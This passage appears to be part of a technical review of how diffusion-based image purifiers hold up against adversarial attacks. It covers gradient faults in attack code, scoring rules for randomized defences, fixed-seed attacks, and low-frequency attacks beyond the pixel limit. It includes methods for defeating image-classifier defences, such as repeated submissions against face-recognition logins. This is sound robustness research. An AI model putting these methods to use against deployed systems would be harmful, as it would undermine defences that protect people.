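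Kassis and colleagues reached the 48.05% with only ten attack steps, which shows that a program can use checkpointing and still produce poor gradients. The result is not a new low, because Lee and Kim's mean for the surrogate is 46.84%. Kassis and colleagues describe their result as slightly better than the surrogate's, but the 48.28% they list for the surrogate is Lee and Kim's mean plus the standard deviation of 1.44 points. On a single run, corrected gradients and the surrogate are about equally strong. Kassis and colleagues found a larger difference on a WideResNet-70-16 by majority vote over ten runs, where exact gradients left 39.45% and the surrogate 43.75%, but that is a difference of only 11 images out of 256.

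The choice of attack also mattered. With the same surrogate gradients, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. This is probably because AutoAttack stops attacking an image after one wrong answer, which may have occurred by chance in a single random run, while PGD keeps adjusting the image towards changes that work on most runs. When Du and colleagues had APGD return the image with the highest loss, the resulting accuracy was within about two percentage points of PGD's. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers.

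The low scores also cast doubt on Nie and colleagues' early finding that randomness makes DiffPure more robust. They compared DiffPure with a version that denoises without adding fresh noise at each step. That version's accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.86%, 31 points lower than the random version's. Better attacks have since removed most of that gap, so a weakness in the original attack probably caused much of it.

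DiffPure no longer appears more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than adversarial training. Lee and Kim list an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 at 66.01% accuracy under PGD, 19 points above DiffPure. Under their attack, adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had found that combining the two defences improved robustness.

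Results for the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier belong in a separate series. Lee and Kim measured 51.13% accuracy under PGD and 66.06% under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues report 17.19% when one wrong answer in ten runs counts as a successful attack, and almost zero under an attack not bound by the pixel limit.

The claim for ℓ2 attacks has held up better. At a limit of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10, Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, and Du and colleagues measured 70.00%. An attack of that size moves the image by about four standard deviations of the noise, compared with ten for the ℓ∞ attack, which may explain why the ℓ2 claim fared better.

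### Guided purification

Some purifiers try to add more noise without losing the picture's content by guiding the denoising. At each step, GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier from 2022, moves the image a little towards the submitted one:

extra change = −c · β(t) · gradient of D(x̂, x) with respect to x̂,

where D measures the difference between the image in progress and the submitted one, and c sets the strength of the pull. The weakness is that the submitted image may be the adversarial one, so the guidance can restore what the noise had covered.

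Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. For D, they tried mean squared error and SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA but not under the stronger attack, because guidance that preserves clean images better also preserves the adversarial perturbation better. A tester who relied on BPDA would have recommended the least robust version for its high clean accuracy.

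Guidance also makes gradients harder to compute. The submitted image affects the output both as the starting point for the noise and as the target of the guidance at every step. An attack program that differentiates only through the starting point misses part of the gradient. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which common software leaves out by default. Kassis and colleagues included both the guidance path and its second derivatives, and lowered GDMP's single-run accuracy to 19.53%.

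They overstate the problem when they call the gradients of earlier attacks on GDMP essentially meaningless. Lee and Kim had already reduced its robust accuracy to 24.06%, and the difference from 19.53% is within the margin of error. The missing guidance gradients matter far more for MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as a guide. Without them, almost no useful gradient reaches the attacker. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the missing gradients restored, AutoAttack reduced this to 25.78%, even though the defence could take a majority vote over 128 runs.

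### Faults in the attack programs

Kassis and colleagues found five faults in earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers. The relative error in the table is the length of the difference between the faulty and the correct gradient, divided by the length of the correct gradient.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | The averaged gradient still varies by chance | Variation falls until about 64 runs |
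| Mismatched times | A software library rounds the time of each step, but the recomputation does not | Relative error above 90% from t\* = 0.03, and 100% at 0.1 |
| Changed randomness | The recomputation draws new noise, or the graphics software picks a different routine | Relative error of 0.007% from the routine alone; new noise matters mainly in guided purifiers |
| Missing guidance | The program ignores the path through the guide | Relative error above 10,000 at GDMP's setting |
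| Mixed step lengths | DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, applies derivatives for long steps to images saved from short ones | Relative error of about 100% at DiffHammer's setting |

New noise does little harm in DiffPure because each step adds its noise at the end. If the program starts from the saved image, the derivative does not depend on the noise.

These measurements are of gradients on individual CIFAR-10 images, not of attack success. Kassis and colleagues say that earlier programs "likely" used the library that rounds the times. They interpret a relative error of 100% as a gradient nearly at right angles to the correct one, but a gradient close to zero would give the same figure. The fall from 62.11% to 48.05% does not show how much each fault contributed, because the two tests also used different images and settings.

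A tester can catch several of the faults. When checkpointing reruns a step, the result should match the image saved during the first run. Kassis and colleagues checked this at every step and got an exact match. This check is not enough for guided purifiers, because a program can reproduce every image and still ignore one of the paths. The tester should also change one pixel value slightly, run the defence with the same random numbers, and compare the change in loss with what the gradient predicts.

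### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why these attacks work. It states that an attack with averaged gradients optimises the purifier's weights, so that the purifier generates images the classifier mislabels. They conclude that the attack targets the purifier "rather than the classifier".

The stored weights never change during an attack. In the theorem, however, they are a function θ(x) of the submitted image, so a change in the image counts as a change in the weights. Suppose a purifier multiplies its input by a fixed weight of 0.5. If the attacker raises the input from 2 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 2. Saying that the weight rose to 1 while the input stayed at 2 would only rename the change in the input.

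The proof concerns Q(x), the average probability of a wrong label over the purifier's random runs. It first writes the gradient of Q in terms of p(u | x), the probability density of each purified image u:

gradient of Q = ∫ P(wrong label | u) · (gradient of p(u | x) with respect to x) du.

The classifier's gradient does not appear here, which is the basis for saying that the attack works on the purifier alone. The proof then rewrites the same quantity as an average over the random noise:

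gradient of Q = E[ Jᵀ · (gradient of P(wrong label | u) with respect to u) ],

where J is the derivative of the purified image with respect to the submitted one. Attack programs compute this second form, and it contains the classifier's gradient as well as the purifier's derivative. Whether the attack seems to target the purifier or the classifier depends on which form one looks at.

The proof establishes the identity behind EOT, but it does not show that following the averaged gradient will produce an adversarial example. A purifier that returned the same picture for every input would satisfy the theorem with J = 0, and no attack could change the classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing also satisfies the theorem, even though it has a proof of robustness.

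The case against DiffPure therefore rests on the experiments, which show that the classifier mislabels many of the purified images and that a purifier is not a fixed filter the attacker can only try to evade. People would have to look at the purified images to tell whether they have stopped looking natural or whether the classifier errs on images that still do, because accuracy figures alone cannot show this.

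Kassis and colleagues conclude from the theorem that special attacks on purifiers are unnecessary once the gradients are correct. Their tests mostly support this. DiffAttack, by Kang, Song and Li, adds a loss at each denoising step to push the image off its denoising path. When Kassis and colleagues rebuilt it with correct gradients, it matched the plain attack on DiffPure under majority voting. On one ImageNet classifier, it did 9.4 points worse than the plain attack.

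Du and colleagues found a different problem with DiffAttack. The DiffAttack paper reported that the attack reduced accuracy under DiffPure to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues saved the adversarial images from DiffAttack's program and purified them again, accuracy was 55.49% on one run and 61.57% when they combined 50 runs. They warn that a program that records success at the first wrong answer can overstate an attack, because that answer may have been due to chance.

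### Purifiers and tools from 2026

Du and colleagues' MEFA framework uses exact gradients throughout. It separates the attack from the scoring, so testers can save the adversarial images and purify them repeatedly. On ImageNet at 4/255, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 to 24% on one run, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues reported. The test used only 100 images, so the margin of error is about eight points, but the drop is about 17 points.

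Du and colleagues' most striking result concerns an energy-based purifier. This kind of model assigns each image an energy, which is low for natural images, and the purifier takes 1,500 small random steps towards lower energy. Earlier testers had used BPDA to save memory. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.80% under attack with BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. Both figures combine answers over 50 runs. Du and colleagues trained this purifier themselves, with smoother internal functions than the published version, so the 6.08% may not apply to the original.

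*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure. Its best noise level on CIFAR-10 was 16, whereas DiffPure's would be about 0.34 on the same scale. Noise at level 16 destroys almost all of the image, so NADD recovers the content by pulling each early denoising step towards the submitted image plus a small random shift. This correction stops before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attacker's changes.

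They report the following results with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and take the figures for DiffPure from Lee and Kim.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD with averaged gradients | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.06% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |

Lee and Kim report 63.60% for DiffPure under AutoAttack, so the 63.06% is probably a copying error. As with DiffPure, AutoAttack gives NADD a much higher score than PGD does, so the PGD figure of 59.52% is the better estimate of NADD's robustness.

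On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues claim a record 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for NADD with a ResNet-50, about two points above the previous best purifier. Lee and Kim measured that purifier's 42.15% with PGD, so if NADD's figure is from AutoAttack, the comparison is biased towards NADD. A two-point difference would also be within the margin of error, since the test used 512 images. Their claim that NADD beats adversarial training holds at most for networks of similar size, because the adversarially trained Swin-L on RobustBench has 59.56% robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit.

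NADD needs at most 38 denoising steps, which Nguyen and colleagues say is few enough to compute full gradients. They also say they used the surrogate where full gradients were infeasible, so some scores may not come from exact gradients. At such high noise levels, nearly all the information about the submitted image reaches the output through the correction's target, much as in MimicDiffusion. An attack that treated the target as a constant would therefore lose most of its gradient. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed against the correction to future work, so 59.52% is a provisional upper bound.

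ADBM, a purifier from 2024, instead trains its diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. Du and colleagues list the ADBM paper among those that strengthened attacks on purifiers through better optimization or checkpointing.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) base *AMRM-Pure* on a model that hides some patches of an image and fills them in from the rest. To fill in a hidden patch, the model weights each visible patch by its relevance. Dou and colleagues found that adversarial changes too small to see shift these weights towards distant, unrelated patches and spoil the reconstruction. Their purifier adjusts the image to undo the shift. One version uses a masked autoencoder and another a diffusion model, and both have variants fine-tuned with the classifier's loss. Dou and colleagues claim the best results so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset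 of photographed house numbers.

AMRM-Pure runs an optimization for every image, like the test-time defences that RobustBench excludes. An exact attack on it again needs second derivatives. The attacker could also search for changes that fool the classifier but barely shift the weights between patches, which would leave the purifier little to correct. The claim of record robustness depends on how well the defence withstands both attacks.

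## Scoring a defence whose answers are random

A random defence such as DiffPure may label the same adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, but Kassis and colleagues point out that most testers purify each finished image only once. One run per image gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it cannot show whether the same images fail every time. For example, a 30% failure rate could mean that the same 30% of images fail on every run, or that every image fails on 30% of runs.

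| Accuracy under attack | Defence A: 30% of images fail on every run, the rest never | Defence B: every image fails on 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run per image | 70% | 70% |
| Correct in all of ten runs | 70% | 3% |
| Correct by majority of ten runs | 70% | 85% to 95%, depending on ties |

An attacker who can try ten times defeats defence B on almost every image, but defeats defence A on no more images than with a single try.

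### Four scores

Suppose a tester purifies and classifies each of S attacked images N times. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if run i on image j gives a wrong label, and 0 if the label is right.

single-run accuracy = 1 − (sum of A₁ⱼ over all images) / S

average accuracy = 1 − (sum of Aᵢⱼ over all runs and images) / (N × S)

worst-of-N accuracy = 1 − (sum over all images of the largest Aᵢⱼ in N runs) / S

majority-vote accuracy = (number of images whose most frequent label in N runs is correct) / S

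Average accuracy estimates the same quantity as single-run accuracy, with less noise. Worst-of-N accuracy counts an image as wrong if any of the N runs misclassifies it. Majority-vote accuracy measures a different system that runs the purifier N times for every submission and returns the most common label, so it gives little information about a product that purifies once.

If an image fails with probability p on each independent run, it survives all N runs with probability (1 − p)^N. The table compares the risk of failing at least one run with the risk of losing a vote.

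| Failure rate per run | At least one wrong answer in ten runs | Six or more wrong in ten | 65 or more wrong in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.001% | practically 0% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 17% | 1% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% | 99% |

A vote over repeated runs usually classifies an image correctly if the defence fails on it less than half the time, and usually misclassifies it otherwise. More runs make both results more predictable. The correct label can also win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are split among several labels.

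Voting over several runs does not stop an attacker from retrying. An attacker who wins 17% of ten-run votes and submits the same image ten times has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. With 128 runs per vote, that chance falls to about 8%.

### Matching the score to the use

An attacker can beat a defence whose answers are random by submitting the same image repeatedly until it works. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, named this weakness the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker doesn't need gradients, only a way to see whether each attempt worked.

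For a login that locks after ten tries, the right score is worst-of-ten accuracy. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, give the example of a laboratory whose face-recognition login allows five attempts, which calls for worst-of-five. They also prove that a tester needs at least as many runs per image as the attacker has tries. If an image gave n wrong answers in N test runs, the best unbiased estimate of its chance of surviving M tries is

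C(N − M, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 runs, one wrong answer and ten tries, the estimate is 10/20, or 50%. No unbiased estimate exists when N is smaller than M. A tester who runs an image once and assumes that ten tries would end the same way will, for an image that fails 5% of the time, put its survival at 95% on average, when the true figure is 60%.

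An attacker may have unlimited tries against a spam or phishing filter. An image that fails on 5% of runs has a 99.4% chance of getting through within 100 tries, and any image with a failure rate above zero gets through eventually. The operator would need to know the share of images that never fail, and worst-of-N accuracy is only an upper bound on that share, however large N is. Average accuracy is enough when the attacker can try each image only once and the operator cares about the total number of errors.

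### DiffHammer

Besides its argument about scoring, DiffHammer introduces an attack. EOT works well if one change to the image can fool most runs. Wang and colleagues argue that the runs of a diffusion purifier often have conflicting weaknesses, so their gradients partly cancel when EOT averages them. At each step, DiffHammer samples ten runs, estimates which of them a single change could fool together, and gives those runs more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates the result through one representative run. The ten runs also score the image from the previous step, so scoring takes no extra computation.

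Three purifiers were tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, using a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. One of them, likelihood maximisation, adjusts an image so that a diffusion model can more accurately predict the noise added to it.

| Purifier | No attack, average | No attack, worst of ten | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98% | 76.56% | 42.54% | 22.66% |
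| GDMP (guided) | 93.26% | 83.79% | 41.64% | 27.54% |
| Likelihood maximisation | 87.77% | 74.61% | 16.15% | 8.01% |

Worst-of-ten scoring counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly in all ten runs. This lowers DiffPure's accuracy by 14 points even without an attack, because the purifier sometimes spoils a clean image. A worst-of-ten score under attack should therefore be compared with the worst-of-ten score on clean images, not with ordinary clean accuracy. Under attack, 32.6% to 46.3% of the images, depending on the purifier, failed in some of their ten runs but not all, and a single run cannot identify such images.

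By the same scoring, an adversarially trained classifier can be less robust with DiffPure than without it. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy by itself. With DiffPure in front, its robust accuracy under the DiffHammer attack was 53.65% on average and 35.55% in the worst of ten runs.

### DiffBreak's repeated runs

Kassis and colleagues repeated this kind of test with their corrected gradients, using AutoAttack on 256 images with the same classifier and limit. They varied the number of runs scored at each attack step.

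| Runs scored per step | DiffPure, worst of N | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst of N | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The rows for one and ten runs differ only in the scoring rule, since both attacks averaged ten gradients per step. In the last row, the attack also differs, averaging 128 gradients per step. Voting helped both purifiers, and ten runs need not take much longer than one if they run in parallel. On an A100, purification took 5.29 seconds for one run, 6.54 seconds for ten in parallel and 26.53 seconds for 128.

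The 17.19% understates the accuracy of a login that allows ten tries. The program scored ten fresh runs at every step and stopped at the first wrong answer, so an image could face up to 1,000 runs in 100 steps. An image that fails on 1% of runs would almost certainly count as broken, although ten tries would succeed only about 10% of the time. In a separate test, Kassis and colleagues purified only the final image, 20 times, and counted any wrong answer as a success for the attack. DiffPure's accuracy was then 35.16% and GDMP's was 8.59%. That attack ran for 20 steps instead of 100, which may explain part of the difference for DiffPure. To test a login, one should finish the attack first and then give the saved image ten fresh runs.

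The effect of the gradients is clearest when the attack and the scoring rule stay the same. When Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffHammer with correct gradients, worst-of-ten accuracy fell from 22.66% to 10.16% for DiffPure and from 27.54% to 7.81% for GDMP. The two teams used different images and numbers of steps, but sampling error alone cannot explain drops this large.

Single-run scores give weaker evidence about gradients. Kassis and colleagues compare their 48.05% for DiffPure with 62.11% from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). However, that paper reports 62.11% for a version of DiffPure retrained on adversarial changes. The original DiffPure scored 55.96% under PGD with 20 steps and ten averaged runs, and 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 runs. The last figure is within one point of 48.05%, so the comparison shows no clear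 gain from the corrected gradients.

Kassis and colleagues dismiss the differences between attacks in worst-of-ten accuracy as random variation. That is doubtful for DiffPure, where 44 of the 256 images survived the plain attack and 26 survived the rebuilt DiffHammer. The two attacks can have had different results on at most 70 images, and even if they differed on all 70, equally strong attacks would produce so uneven a split less than one time in twenty. DiffHammer had no such advantage against GDMP, where it did worse than the plain attack by majority vote, leaving accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.80%.

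### MimicDiffusion

After Kassis and colleagues restored the missing guidance gradients, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78%, scored by majority vote over 128 runs. Robust accuracy was 2.73% when a single wrong answer in 128 runs counted as a successful attack. The fall from 92.67% to 2.73% therefore reflects both the restored gradients and the changed scoring rule.

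The scores of 2.73% and 25.78% differ only because of the scoring rule, since both attacks used the restored gradients. The rule therefore accounts for 23 points. The drop from 92.67% to 25.78% is mostly due to the stronger attack. A vote can go wrong only if at least half the runs are wrong. If 7.33% of runs failed under the original attack, at most 14.66% of images can have failed on half their runs or more, so a vote would have scored about 85% or better. The change of rule thus explains at most seven of the 67 points lost. The attack explains the rest, probably mainly through the restored gradients, though averaging over 128 runs may have helped. A single-run score with the corrected gradients would show this more directly, but Kassis and colleagues do not report one.

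### Attacks that share the random numbers

An attacker with exact gradients still does not know which noise the defence will draw. A fixed-seed test gives the attacker the random numbers that the defence will use when the tester scores the image. The defence then acts as a deterministic classifier, so the attack does not need to average over random draws. Liu and colleagues ran such tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a version of DiffPure with a smaller denoising network.

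| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar drop. Their CIFAR-10 purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under plain PGD, 59.3% when PGD averaged over runs, and 23.7% with shared noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

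In an earlier test, Lucas and colleagues measured 88% for DiffPure with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed seed. They came to the opposite conclusion, that the denoising itself provided most of the robustness. But both figures were probably far too high, because they used the attack code published with DiffPure, whose gradients were inaccurate.

Even a perfect attacker does worse without knowing the noise, so Liu and Wei go too far in attributing the whole difference between secret and shared noise to gradient masking. Suppose a purifier has two equally likely noise patterns, one change to the image defeats only the first, another defeats only the second, and no permitted change defeats both. Accuracy with shared noise is 0%. With secret noise, a single try can succeed at most half the time, however good the attacker's gradients are, but at least one of ten tries would succeed with probability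 99.9%.

Real purifiers seem to resemble this example to some degree. Liu and Wei compared the changes that PGD found under two different seeds and measured a correlation of only 0.08. The change found by averaging over runs correlated at 0.17 with the best change for a given seed. Liu and colleagues also attacked 128 known noise patterns at once, and the loss rose much less than when they attacked one. They used a single gradient step, so a stronger attack might still find a change that works for most patterns. The fixed-seed tests show that much of the measured robustness depends on keeping the noise secret, but they do not show how much of it is real protection against a single try and how much is due to weaknesses in the attack.

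The undefended classifier in Liu and colleagues' test scored 0%, so the accuracy that remains with shared noise must have another source. Liu and Wei attribute it to compression. With the noise fixed, purification shrank the radius of a cloud of slightly altered images from 1.00 to 0.24, leaving the attacker less room to reach a wrong label. With fresh noise on every run, the radius grew to 3.28.

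Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and fixing the seed makes retries with the same image useless. But the seed must then stay secret, and if it leaks, the score with shared noise applies.

### A purifier with no secret noise

In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) designed a purifier for this test. It searches near the submitted image for one that a denoising network reconstructs well from noisy copies, favouring images for which small changes barely affect the reconstruction error. It draws the noise from fixed seeds that the attacker knows. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 85.68% clean accuracy and 69.08% robust accuracy.

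The best earlier result they cite with shared noise is 39.16%, from a purifier that Liu and colleagues trained on adversarial changes. That training raised accuracy by 34 points when the noise was shared, from 4.98%, but by only about four when it was secret, from 42.19% to 46.48%. A fixed-seed test can thus show an improvement in purification that an ordinary test largely misses.

The comparison with PurSAMERE is uneven, though. Hoang and colleagues attacked it only with BPDA, treating the purified image as identical to the input when computing gradients, while Liu and colleagues used full gradients, according to Kassis and colleagues. BPDA can be unreliable against a long purification loop, as Du and colleagues found with their energy-based purifier, and PurSAMERE's loop has 232 steps.

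Hoang and colleagues also varied how far the purifier may move an image. As the permitted ℓ2 distance rose from 2 to 3, robust accuracy rose from 48.17% to 69.08% and clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 85.68%. Better purification would produce this pattern, but so would an approximate gradient in BPDA that becomes less accurate the further the purifier moves the image. Running BPDA for 200 steps instead of 20 gave a robust accuracy of 67.9% on 1,000 images, but the longer attack used the same approximate gradient, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

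A deterministic purifier is at least easier to check, because noise doesn't interfere with query attacks or with the grid search that Lucas and colleagues propose. The search picks one to six directions in which to change an image and tries a grid of combinations within the limit. On k-Winners-Take-All, it found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable within these small sets of directions, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. If PurSAMERE showed a gap similar to the one on k-Winners-Take-All, that would be strong evidence of gradient masking, and an attack with exact gradients could then show how much of the 69.08% is real.

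## Testing beyond the stated pixel limit

Nearly all the scores so far are for attacks that stay within a norm limit. That limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person still sees the original content in the altered image, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. A person can see different content in an image that is within the limit, or the original content in one that exceeds it.

*It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a slightly rotated picture, which may look the same as the original but is far from it in the ℓ2 norm. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel has a similar effect. Where black meets white, some pixel values change by all 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit of 8.

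A small change can also alter the correct label. Suppose a street photograph of 224×224 pixels contains a distant speed-limit sign, and changing 20 pixels is enough to turn its 30 into an 80. Changing those pixels by half their range in all three colours gives an ℓ2 change of about 3.9. Brightening the whole photograph by 4/255, which hardly anyone would notice, gives about 6.1. A classifier whose output stayed the same under every change of up to 6.1 would therefore misread the altered sign. Certificates have the same limitation, since their radii are also measured in a norm.

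### Other ways to limit a change

A spatial attack moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The new value at position (i, j) is the original value at a nearby position:

x′(i, j) = x( (i, j) + V(i, j) ).

The limit applies to the displacements V, which set how far each pixel moves, and not to the pixel values. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues smooth the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together and the picture bends without breaking up.

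A patch attack may change anything inside a small region, so it is limited by area. On a 32×32 image, a 5×5 patch covers 2.4% of the pixels but can use the full range of colours. Kang and colleagues mention attacks that put patches on stop signs or use altered eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. They left such attacks out of their own tests because each needs a physical object and suits only one kind of image.

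Perceptual limits try to measure visual similarity directly. The most common measure is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal values:

LPIPS(x, x′) = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w · (f(x) − f(x′))‖².

Here f is the rescaled list of internal values at one position in a layer, and w is a set of weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0. LPIPS penalises a slight rotation less than a norm does, but it is itself a neural network, and imperceptible changes can reverse which of two images it scores as closer to a third. An attack that has to keep LPIPS low might similarly find visible changes that LPIPS scores too low.

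### DiffBreak's low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues attacked purifiers under an LPIPS limit of 0.05. They adapted a method from *UnMarker* (2024), in which Kassis and Hengartner remove hidden watermarks from images. An ordinary gradient attack pushes neighbouring pixels in different directions and produces a fine-grained pattern. The low-frequency attack instead passes the altered image through a chain of smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and so spread the changes over wider areas. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but this attack learns separate weights for each pixel. Neighbours of a very different colour count for little, which keeps edges sharp. The attack minimises

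classifier's margin for the correct label + c · max(LPIPS − 0.05, 0),

so the penalty applies only when the image exceeds the limit.

Smooth changes probably survive purification because the purifier's noise is equally strong in coarse and fine patterns, while natural images have most of their variation in coarse ones. The noise therefore hides fine detail, which the diffusion model has to regenerate, but leaves broad shading largely intact. Kassis and colleagues add that smooth changes can be larger before they become noticeable.

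The table compares this attack with AutoAttack at the usual limits, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Both attacks used exact gradients and were tested against a majority vote over 128 runs on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Classifier and purifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure | 92.2% | 47.7% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, GDMP | 92.2% | 32.8% | 0.39% |
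| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure | 77.0% | 29.7% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, DiffPure | 77.3% | 32.8% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, GDMP | 75.0% | 32.8% | 0.39% |

The highest score, 3.13%, is eight images out of 256. Voting gave purifiers partial protection against AutoAttack but almost none here. The comparison does not show how much of the drop is due to smoothness, because an LPIPS limit of 0.05 may also allow pixel changes much larger than 8/255. Running the low-frequency attack under both limits would separate the two causes.

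Kassis and colleagues also tried StAdv, an older spatial attack, which also defeated the purifiers under majority vote. On ImageNet, it visibly damaged the images, and with gentler settings it no longer converged. On CIFAR-10, they judged the damage unnoticeable, since images that small look blurry anyway. So at least on CIFAR-10, the evidence that purifiers fail outside the pixel limit does not depend on LPIPS alone.

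### Whether such an attack refutes the defence

A defender who claimed robustness only at 8/255 can rightly object that the low-frequency attack falls outside the threat model. The same objection applies to adversarial training, although the attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 to 0.78%, or two images out of 256. Because the attack brings the accuracy of both kinds of defence close to zero, it also cannot show which is better.

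Researchers have promoted purifiers as more than a defence against one norm. *TARO*, a purification paper from May 2026, gives the usual argument that adversarial training tends to protect only against the kind of change used in training, which motivates cleaning the image instead. Nie and colleagues themselves tested DiffPure against StAdv. An attack outside the pixel limit is a fair test of such a broad claim, provided people still recognise the altered pictures. Testers can avoid the dispute over fairness by stating and scoring a separate claim for each kind of change, such as displacements of up to one pixel or an LPIPS distance of up to 0.05.

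The threshold of 0.05 has less support than Kassis and colleagues suggest. They write that earlier work had "proven" that it guarantees stealth and quality, citing *UnMarker* and the paper by Hao and colleagues. Hao and colleagues state that two images still look similar at an LPIPS of around 0.1. Their examples include a mushroom with almost no visible change at 0.030 and a bird at 0.097 with a more visible change that they call acceptable. Their purpose was to hide pictures from reverse image search, where some visible change does little damage.

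For photographs of that kind, 0.05 looks cautious. But the examples were 299 pixels wide, so they provide little evidence about CIFAR-10 images, which are 32×32 pixels. LPIPS values also depend on which network computes them. Kassis and colleagues print sample images for each system they attacked, and acknowledge that calibrating a different measure could require user studies. A small study would help with LPIPS too. People could name the object in each altered image, to test whether the content survives, and then try to pick the altered image out of a pair, to test whether the change is noticeable.

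### TARO's reported resistance

*TARO* describes a purifier that withstood the low-frequency attack in its designers' tests. It adjusts the submitted image in 20 steps. At each step, it adds noise at two different levels and denoises both copies. The heavily noised copy yields a coarse estimate that should contain little of the attack, and the lightly noised copy yields a fine estimate with more detail. The image then moves towards

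target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse),

where γ sets how much detail returns. The version in this test, TARO-2-AA, also uses a second model, trained on adversarial changes, to judge whether the difference between the submitted and the cleaned image resembles an attack. AAOpt, an earlier purifier from the same designers, has this second model but works at one noise level per step.

| Purifier (CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10) | Attack on the purifier itself | Images built against DiffPure |
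|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with a newer diffusion model | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% | 94.7% |

The designers, Wesego and Rooshenas, ran these attacks themselves. With only 64 images per trial, the margin of error on 90.1% could be about seven points, which is too wide to rank TARO-2-AA above AAOpt. Both scores are still well above 0%.

DiffPure's collapse shows that the attack program worked on an ordinary purifier, but not that it worked on TARO, where exact gradients need second derivatives. In *TARO*, adding the missing second derivatives to the attack cut the robust accuracy of CLIPure, another purifier that optimizes each image, from a reported figure of up to 91.1% to 0.0%. TARO-2-AA kept 87.5% on 128 images under a version of AutoAttack that included these derivatives. For the low-frequency test, however, *TARO* specifies neither the type of gradient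 nor the LPIPS limit, and it averages 20 random runs, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128.

The results for plain TARO, which lacks the second model, are another reason for caution. It scored 88.3% under PGD at 8/255 with approximate gradients, but 71.1% under AutoAttack with full gradients. Under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, it scored 69.2%, and its designers explain that smoother, more widely spread changes are harder for it to correct. Low-frequency changes are smooth and widely spread, so the 90.1% may owe a lot to the second model and the attacks in its training data. If so, it is weaker evidence of protection against unforeseen attacks.

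An independent tester could settle much of this by using the low-frequency attack with full gradients and 128 runs, then raising the LPIPS limit step by step. If accuracy stayed near 90% when the limit allowed the attack to replace the picture, the attack would be faulty.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

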